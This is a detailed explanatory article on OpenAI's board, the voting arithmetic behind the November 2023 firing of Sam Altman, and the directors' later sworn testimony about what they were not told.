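# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley on OpenAI's board and the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

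## The two directors, the board's powers and the dispute over its seats

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley are former directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 they and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he got his job back within five days. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats in the deal that reinstated him. Both have since argued, in print and under oath, that a board designed to hold an AI company to its public promises could not do so in practice.

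McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, when OpenAI was still purely a research charity. It announced a profit-making arm four months later. Toner came from policy research. She studied chemical engineering in Melbourne, worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing learning Chinese and researching AI and defence. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. She is now the think tank's interim executive director. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until late 2021, when he invited her to take his place.

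Toner and McCauley explained why they had accepted their board seats in a May 2024 op-ed for The Economist. They wrote that they had been "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's approach to self-governance could serve as a model for responsible AI development. They used the term self-governance to mean that a company relies on its own structure and rules, not the state, to keep it acting in the public interest. Their hopes therefore depended on OpenAI's unusual legal structure.

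### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. It was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, for the public's benefit and not to be "organized for the private gain of any person". A federal judge recounted this history in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return.

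The caps on investors' profits were high. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for the right to as much as $20 billion of profit, then $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more for up to $60 billion, a cap that would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. Microsoft could therefore eventually receive $92 billion or more on its $13 billion. The cap for all investors combined was "north of $250 billion", and the charity would share in what was left over only beyond that point. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. For any period its directors could plan for, the charity kept only its control of the subsidiary.

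That control belonged to the nonprofit board. An ordinary company's directors answer to the shareholders who elect them, but a charity has no shareholders. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission, which OpenAI had publicly promised to put ahead of investors' returns. Microsoft held a minority stake in the business and had no board seat. The directors chose new members themselves, so a dispute over a seat was also a dispute over who would interpret the mission.

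Some people inside OpenAI doubted the arrangement well before 2023. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to take the nonprofit out of "formal control". The stated reason was that a charity gets into legal trouble if its assets enrich private parties, which is a constant risk when it runs a fast-growing business. The nonprofit still remained in charge until after the events of November 2023, and OpenAI did not complete a restructuring until October 2025.

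OpenAI described some of its directors as independent. In sworn testimony, Toner defined an independent director as "one with no financial interest in OpenAI", according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Alex Heath's 2026 article for The Verge based on court files. Sutskever, the chief scientist, clearly had a financial interest. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote in a text message that buying out the staff would cost $25 billion or $29 billion, depending on whether the total included Sutskever's vested shares. Altman counted as independent although he was the chief executive, but Toner came to dispute this once she learned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. The definition covers only financial interests, so an old friend of the chief executive, or somebody who owes him a favour, can meet it. It is more useful here to distinguish between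 insiders, who worked at OpenAI, and outside directors, who did not.

### Four signatures out of six

OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, a document that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. The majority did not have to warn the other directors, so it could act before they knew.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Three members left that year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who also worked for Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who was running for president. No one replaced them, which left three insiders and three outside directors. The insiders were Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who was the board's chairman and OpenAI's president. The outside directors were Toner, McCauley and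 D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

A majority of the six-member board was four, so the three outside directors could not remove Altman by themselves. Brockman was Altman's close ally, so only Sutskever could provide the fourth signature. On the old board of nine, those four would have needed one more signature, from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. The table below shows how other scenarios would have turned out, assuming that an ally of Altman would always have refused to sign and, except where stated, that Sutskever would have signed as he did.

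| Board | Directors | Signatures needed | Signatures available | Could they remove Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stood in November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The same, but Sutskever refuses | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |
| An ally of Altman replaces one outside director | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |
| One outside director leaves and the seat stays empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| One ally joins | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
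| Two allies join | 8 | 5 | 4 | No |
| A safety expert joins and sides with the outside directors; Sutskever refuses | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Altman would have kept his job if a supporter had replaced one of the directors who voted to remove him, or if two supporters had joined the board. Adding one supporter would not have been enough. The last row shows that with one more like-minded outsider, the outside directors could have removed him without the vote of Sutskever or any other insider.

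Leaving a seat empty was riskier for the outside directors than it looks. With three insiders and three outsiders on the board, neither group could appoint anyone without help from the other. If one outsider had left, the insiders would have held three of the five occupied seats, enough to fill the vacancies with people they chose if they voted together. Directors are less predictable than this, as Sutskever showed by signing and then changing his mind within days. But the vote count explains why people who agreed on little else cared so much about who got the next seat.

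### Musk's lawsuit and the sworn record

Most of what is public about those arguments comes from a lawsuit that Musk brought over a different matter. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, left its board in February 2018 and started a competing AI company in 2023. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, first in a California state court and then in a federal one. His main claim in *Musk v. Altman* was that they had breached a charitable trust by taking gifts meant for a public purpose and using the resulting organisation for private profit. He accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI called the case "baseless and a part of his ongoing pattern of harassment", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

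In pretrial depositions in 2025, lawyers in the case questioned Toner, McCauley, Altman, Sutskever and others under oath. Thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of those depositions, were unsealed in January 2026, around the time Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided the main claims should go to a jury. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) dates the unsealing to the week before 16 January. Jurors in Oakland watched Toner on video in early May, according to the Daily Journal. They also watched McCauley, whose appearance Lopatto (2026) covered in The Verge's live blog of the trial.

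The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, welcomed the result but acknowledged that it did not settle whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal by late May.

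The jury did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the questions on the verdict form covered the time limits, the alleged breach of trust, unjust enrichment, Microsoft's role, and two defences based on Musk's delay and his own conduct. The jurors answered the two questions on time limits and, as the form instructed, skipped the rest. The directors testified under oath, and Altman's lawyers had every reason to challenge their testimony, but no court has ruled on whether it is accurate.

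### Who should have the next seat

The longest-running dispute was over appointing a director with expertise in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. According to Heath, OpenAI considered four candidates before the firing. None of them joined the board. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on training models from human feedback; Jacob Steinhardt, who taught statistics and computer science at Berkeley; and Ajeya Cotra, who studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy.

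A lawyer asked Toner whether Altman had been "dragging his feet", and she agreed that this was "a fair description". When asked whether his actions had left the board deadlocked over adding a safety expert, she said only that he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. Altman proposed his own candidates, who generally had "more of a commercial startup background". When McCauley was asked whether his foot-dragging was one of the incidents behind the dismissal, she answered less directly, saying that the process's failure to produce new independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns".

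This testimony describes a stalemate in which both sides held out. There was a respectable case for Altman's preference. By October 2023 investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, and a board of six could well have used more people who had built a large company. The outside directors could reply that OpenAI already had plenty of commercial judgment, and that a board charged with the safety of AGI ought to include someone who had studied it. Both arguments may have been sincere, but given the vote count, each also suited the people making it.

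By Toner's account, the proposal to remove D'Angelo is harder to explain as an honest disagreement over qualifications. She traced the background to the summer of 2022, when the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March, and D'Angelo began to take a more active part. Over the following months the directors discussed which outside interests were acceptable, since several of them had ties to AI companies. They agreed that a director should not be closely involved with a company that trained its own frontier language models in competition with OpenAI.

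In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. The conflict was Poe, a Quora product that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Quora did not train such models, so Toner replied that Poe was not a reason for him to step down. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing confusion inside the company. Toner telephoned Altman and urged him to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone discussed removing him. She testified that Altman agreed and that the matter then seemed settled. She later learned that he had either not spoken to D'Angelo or had told him only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a rival lab. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to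 remove D'Angelo "because he had been providing more active governance".

Records or other witnesses could confirm the emails and the phone call, but the motive is Toner's inference. The shift from one reason to another supports that inference, as does the failure to pursue either with D'Angelo himself. But a director whose company buys from OpenAI and also promotes a rival's models has a real conflict by ordinary corporate standards, whatever standard this board had set. The executives had also discussed conflicts before April 2023. Messages from October 2022 show them arguing over Hoffman, who had co-founded a competing lab, Inflection, while serving as a director. Sutskever felt "betrayed". Altman thought the decision careless but called Hoffman "generally a good board member", and recalled that he had backed OpenAI when no one else would. The exchange may show that Altman worried about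 competitors all along, or that he was more forgiving of a conflict when the director was a supporter.

D'Angelo kept his seat, and seven months later he was one of the four directors who signed Altman's dismissal. In the autumn Altman had also challenged Toner's seat, which weighed heavily in the decision to dismiss him.

After Hurd left the board, while Altman still expected him to return, Altman suggested making a personal contribution to Hurd's campaign, which Toner recalled as several hundred thousand dollars. She, McCauley and D'Angelo all told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner took the suggestion as "a sign of total disregard for the board's independence". That is a strong reading of a payment that was never made, and the episode could equally show outside directors doing their job and a chief executive listening. It does expose the weakness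 in OpenAI's definition of independence, because Hurd could have accepted the money, returned to the board and still had no financial interest in OpenAI.

McCauley raised a similar worry about Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman when Altman returned. She doubted that he could make impartial decisions about Altman. Altman had suggested him as a director months earlier, during the stalled search, and D'Angelo had interviewed him. McCauley recalled, hedging several times, that Taylor may have raised this concern himself in the interview, telling D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him.

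## What the directors say they were not told

The outside directors could remove Altman with Sutskever's signature, but most of what they knew about OpenAI came from Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all had other jobs. Questioned under oath in October 2025, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He did not think Toner attended every meeting in person, and he had not often dealt with either of them in 2023.

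Outside directors can ask questions, read what management sends them and vote, but they cannot ask about a product they have never heard of or tell from a presentation whether a safety review took place. An ordinary board can at least check a chief executive's claims against audited accounts. There are no comparable figures for whether a company is building AGI responsibly, so OpenAI's outside directors depended unusually heavily on Altman to volunteer bad news.

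The outside directors could have learned things from people other than Altman. Brockman and Sutskever were also insiders on the board, so when Toner says that "the board" did not know something, she can usually mean only the outside directors. Either man could have told them. So could the executives who reported to Altman, although he seems to have discouraged one of them, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises reporting on this by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. After Murati complained to Altman about his management, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and stopped only when she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, it damaged oversight more than most of the omissions Toner later listed, because it cut off a way for the board to learn about Altman from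 someone else.

The directors could also have done more to inform themselves. Nathan, an outside tester of GPT-4, wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board had not tried the model before its early release. The directors had seen a demonstration in the summer of 2022, and presumably they only had to ask for access.

### Toner's interview and McCauley's list

Toner first gave her account at length on The TED AI Show, a podcast, on 28 May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright to the board. He could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, she said, but all four directors who fired him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe" what he told them.

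Toner gave four examples. In her 2025 deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the dismissal, which only partly overlap with Toner's examples. She confirmed most of them by answering "yes" to a lawyer's description, so the wording of the list is largely the lawyer's.

| Incident | Toner's interview | McCauley's deposition | The complaint against Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Yes | Yes | Withheld information |
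| Ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Yes | Not on the list | Withheld information |
| Approval of three GPT-4 enhancements | In general terms | Yes | False statement to the board |
| GPT-4 test in India | Not named | Yes | Withheld information |
| Lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo | Not named | Yes | False statement to Murati |
| McCauley's view of Toner's seat | Yes | Yes | False statement to Sutskever |
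| Search for a safety expert | No | Yes | Delay |

The last column matters because listeners could easily hear the podcast as a list of lies. Toner complained that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch or the ownership of the fund, which is different from lying. A false statement is also a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The dispute over a safety expert was part of the longer struggle over board seats and is weak evidence about his honesty either way.

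### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner told jurors she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

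OpenAI staff reasonably answer that they planned ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and did not expect it to attract much attention. Andrew Mayne, a former employee, noted that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available to outside developers since March 2022. On that view, the company was only adding a chat window to an old product, and few chief executives would tell their directors about such a change.

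The answer disputes how important the omission was, but doesn't deny it happened. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about such a large event happening without any communication to them. Her testimony should be discounted somewhat, because she had worked for Musk, his lawyers both called her as a witness and represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But she wasn't hostile to Altman, and texted him her support after the board fired him.

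Zilis was also describing a reaction to something that had already become "massive". OpenAI may not have foreseen that before the launch, and failing to mention a minor preview is weak evidence of deceit. Toner's lack of surprise is more telling, because it suggests that the directors had come to expect not to be told about new products.

### The Startup Fund

Toner testified that the board learned by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board for an explanation, and the directors discovered Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed.

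Heath quotes her on the two concerns this raised. The first was fairness to investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund, and its engineers were giving time and expertise to companies in the portfolio, but the people who had invested in OpenAI might not benefit. The second was that Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director. OpenAI's rules required a majority of directors to have no financial interest in the business, and Brockman and Sutskever both had one. If the fund gave Altman one as well, only three of the six directors in November 2023 met the requirement, one short of a majority.

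Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, which held $175 million according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. OpenAI said he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. In February 2024 the company said it had wanted to start quickly, and its structure made it simplest to register the fund under Altman's name. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By April 2024 Altman no longer owned the fund.

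OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it does not answer the complaint that Altman did not disclose the arrangement. A person can legally own a fund without having any claim on its profits, and in that case Altman's description of himself as independent was accurate in substance. The fund dated from 2021, so the temporary arrangement lasted about three years, and he could have resolved the problem at any point with a sentence to the directors. The larger suggestion, that he was secretly making money from OpenAI while claiming not to, lacks evidence.

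### Three safety reviews

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body separate from the board of directors, reviewed risky models before release. Toner told jurors that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that no clear-cut test shows whether a model is safe. She said the reviewers' methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Because the directors had no test result to read for themselves, they needed to know whether the reviewers had looked at a model and what they had decided. In the podcast, Toner said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about this "on multiple occasions".

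McCauley's list includes the incident she probably had in mind. In the winter of 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. According to Hagey, Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Of the safety incidents, this one bears most directly on the dismissal, because Altman was telling the board itself about a checkable fact. He may have believed that the other two approvals were virtually certain, but the directors would still have relied on a false statement if Toner had not asked.

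Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint body's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. According to Hagey, the outside directors heard about it only because an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* attributes the test to Microsoft and faults Altman only for not disclosing it. McCauley confirmed this narrower complaint. How serious the nondisclosure was depends on when Altman learned that Microsoft had skipped the review.

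The third case, which has the best first-hand evidence, concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she found the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". She sent the model through the review anyway, to be safe. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No".

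Murati also called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men, which could mean a misunderstanding. Altman could have misheard Kwon or taken a tentative remark as a decision. His statement had no effect on the review, and he made it to an executive, not to the board. The directors saw screenshots about it, as McCauley noted in her deposition. As in the earlier incident with the three enhancements, Altman reportedly gave someone a reason to think that a safety step was complete or unnecessary, and the person who checked found otherwise.

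### "Decoding Intentions" and Toner's seat

In October 2023 Toner's think tank published "Decoding Intentions", a paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It discusses how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. One way is to send "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it doesn't keep the promise.

"Decoding Intentions" included two examples from AI companies. It credited OpenAI for the GPT-4 system card, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them, but argued that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this signal and pushed competitors to hurry. The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. It interpreted the delay as a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting"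 that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls this "some implied criticism", a fair description of a few paragraphs in a long policy paper. Altman took it more seriously. In an email that The New York Times reported that November, he complained that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he found it a strange thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

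Toner's complaint is about what Altman did after she publicly compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival. A chief executive may reasonably object to a director doing that, but Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley denied under oath that she had said this.

This mattered because removing Toner required four signatures. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, if he was willing, could have supplied three, and McCauley's would have been the fourth. If Sutskever believed McCauley had already decided that Toner should go, he had good reason to think the matter was settled.

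Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker in December 2023 that, according to a person familiar with Altman's view, Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board. He may have turned a lukewarm remark from McCauley into an endorsement, as people do when they want agreement. But he was telling one director what another thought about who should sit on the board, and misreporting that carelessly is nearly as harmful as doing it deliberately.

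Toner thinks the press has "way overplayed" the paper. She says the episode came in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman, and that it further damaged their trust in him.

### The Sutskever memos

Toner told jurors that the discussions that led to the firing began when Sutskever brought her his concerns. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson' in trial*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. In the podcast she had described two executives who came to the board that October with documents and screenshots, and who used the phrase "psychological abuse". The court record suggests that these executives were Sutskever and Murati.

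Sutskever put his case in a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. He wrote them because one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other.

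Sutskever had direct knowledge of some of the episodes he described, such as Altman telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Other complaints were more about management than honesty. In one, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

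Much of the rest came from Murati. Sutskever testified that she had supplied most or all of the screenshots, including every one in the section on GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Kwon about that model, and did not know whether it had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had favoured or opposed sending it there. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman had led before OpenAI, pushed him out for "similar behaviors". Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Toner repeated in the podcast that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied this. He said Altman could not run both organisations and chose OpenAI when asked to pick one. Graham is on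 good terms with Altman, but he was in a position to know, and the memo contains nothing that outweighs his account.

The memos, Murati's testimony and the directors' recollections are therefore not independent of one another. On GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley relied on the screenshots and Sutskever relied on Murati, so the claim rests on Murati's account and whatever Kwon would say. Murati is a fairly good witness. She had direct knowledge, testified under oath, and had no wish to vindicate the board, whose process she said could not be trusted. In November 2023 she had wanted Altman to return. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some interest in how people see OpenAI. The other incidents rest on different evidence. Toner and Zilis both described the ChatGPT launch from their own experience as directors, and McCauley knew firsthand what she had said about Toner.

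Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers put much of this to Altman when he took the stand in May 2026, drawing on testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial does not explain why his account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's.

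Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had learned from the affair "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should invite further investigation. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors interview several people, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Asked why he had not approached them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so.

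## The vote, the five days that followed and the resignations

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the outside directors asked him for screenshots. He told the jury in May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which was the case after three directors left in 2023.

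### From a conversation to a signed consent

The request for screenshots came out of conversations Sutskever had in autumn 2023, first with Toner and then with McCauley and D'Angelo as well. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he answered "Termination" when asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Toner said in her podcast interview that the two executives who complained in October, apparently Sutskever and Murati, thought Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and did not expect him to change. Murati, however, testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The directors would soon need her support, so it mattered whether she had been asking them to fire Altman or only to make him a better manager.

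The outside directors considered the dismissal for more than a month. They had already been trying to get better information from Altman, and they could have kept trying, reprimanded him, or opened a formal investigation. Any of these would have alerted him that his job was in danger. They expected him to fight, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a written consent that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Around noon the next day Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call and read him a short statement. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft learned of the plan moments before the directors carried it out.

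| Date (2023) | The directors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 November | Announced the dismissal | Brockman and three researchers resigned; investors paused a purchase of staff shares |
| Sat 18 November | Discussed resigning and reinstating Altman; talked to Anthropic that day or the next | Altman gathered advisers and lawyers at his house |
| Sun 19 November | Negotiated with Altman, then chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive | Dozens of employees said they would resign |
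| Mon 20 November | Lost Sutskever's support | Microsoft announced jobs for Altman and Brockman; nearly all the staff signed a letter against the board |
| Tue 21 to Wed 22 November | Agreed to a new board | Altman returned as chief executive |

### An accusation without an example

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but, on legal advice, gave no example. An internal memo to staff then ruled out "malfeasance". Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who also sat on Microsoft's board, called around to check for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. On Sunday the directors issued another statement, which said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company but again described no incident.

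Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the firing on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, quotes the reply Toner posted after stepping down: "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In December Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, but she declined to give details until her podcast interview the following May.

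### Why the power to dismiss did not hold

The outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, never formally lost control. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, so the three still had a majority when Sutskever withdrew his support. They could have kept Shear as interim chief executive for as long as they liked, but they could not make anyone work for him.

Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within hours of the firing, it put the deal on hold and signalled that the purchase would probably go ahead only if Altman returned. Many employees stood to make millions from the sale, so almost everyone at the company had a personal reason to want the decision reversed.

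Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, then announced a new AI group under Altman and Brockman and offered to hire every OpenAI employee. He testified that he had feared the people leaving would start their own company and that he wanted to "hang onto the band", as Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, it also had rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. If it had hired the staff as well, it could have rebuilt most of OpenAI outside the charity's control.

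Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees would have been expensive, since it meant buying out their equity. Microsoft never had to pay, and nobody knows how many people would have moved. But the offer made the threat of mass resignation much more credible and made employees much less afraid to sign it.

The staff's letter to the board appeared on Monday. The usual count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 percent. Field gives "more than 750", probably because people kept signing after the first reports. The signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". They were complaining about process and had not seen the evidence against Altman, so the letter is weak evidence that they would have thought him honest if they had.

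### Murati and Sutskever change sides

Murati's name came first on the letter. She had been Sutskever's main source and, for two days, the board's choice to run the company. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive, and that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". On Monday morning she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign".

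Toner sharply criticized Murati under oath, calling her "remarkably passive" and saying she had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring about the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, but Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that.

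Murati's actions can also be read more sympathetically. She has said that the board asked for feedback and that everything she told it was accurate. She may have described a bad manager honestly and still been horrified when the company started to collapse. Robertson and colleagues quote her testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If Toner's account is right, the directors also made a serious mistake, because their plan depended on Murati defending it and they do not seem to have made sure beforehand that she would.

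Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plan to absorb employees. On Monday he signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" without Altman. Musk's lawyer asked whether Sutskever, who held vested shares worth roughly $4 billion, had been worried about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he said. Nobody can check that, but the executives around him were making the same prediction about the company.

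### The call with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that while Altman was negotiating his return, on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which ended the talks almost at once.

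Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that none of them was against it. Toner seemed to him the most supportive. He could not say for certain that anyone had argued for it.

Toner has disputed this. In a post on X quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she denied having made the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. She was milder in testimony played at the trial, saying that the directors had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI and that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

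Much of this conflict may be about what counts as support. Sutskever hated the idea, so he could easily have seen a colleague who was willing to discuss it as an advocate. Their accounts of the call differ less than the headlines suggested, because Sutskever never claimed to know who had arranged it. No other director's account is on the public record, so the rest remains unsettled.

The merger talks with Anthropic did not help the directors' reputation. Toner's October paper had already favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI's lawyer pointed out in the deposition that Karnofsky, who had brought Toner onto the board, was married to Daniela Amodei. However, OpenAI's charter had promised since 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. That made a merger with such a rival less strange for this charity than for an ordinary company. But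 the promise was meant for a time when AGI was close, and the directors were considering a merger to get out of a crisis they had started.

### "Consistent with the mission"

At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

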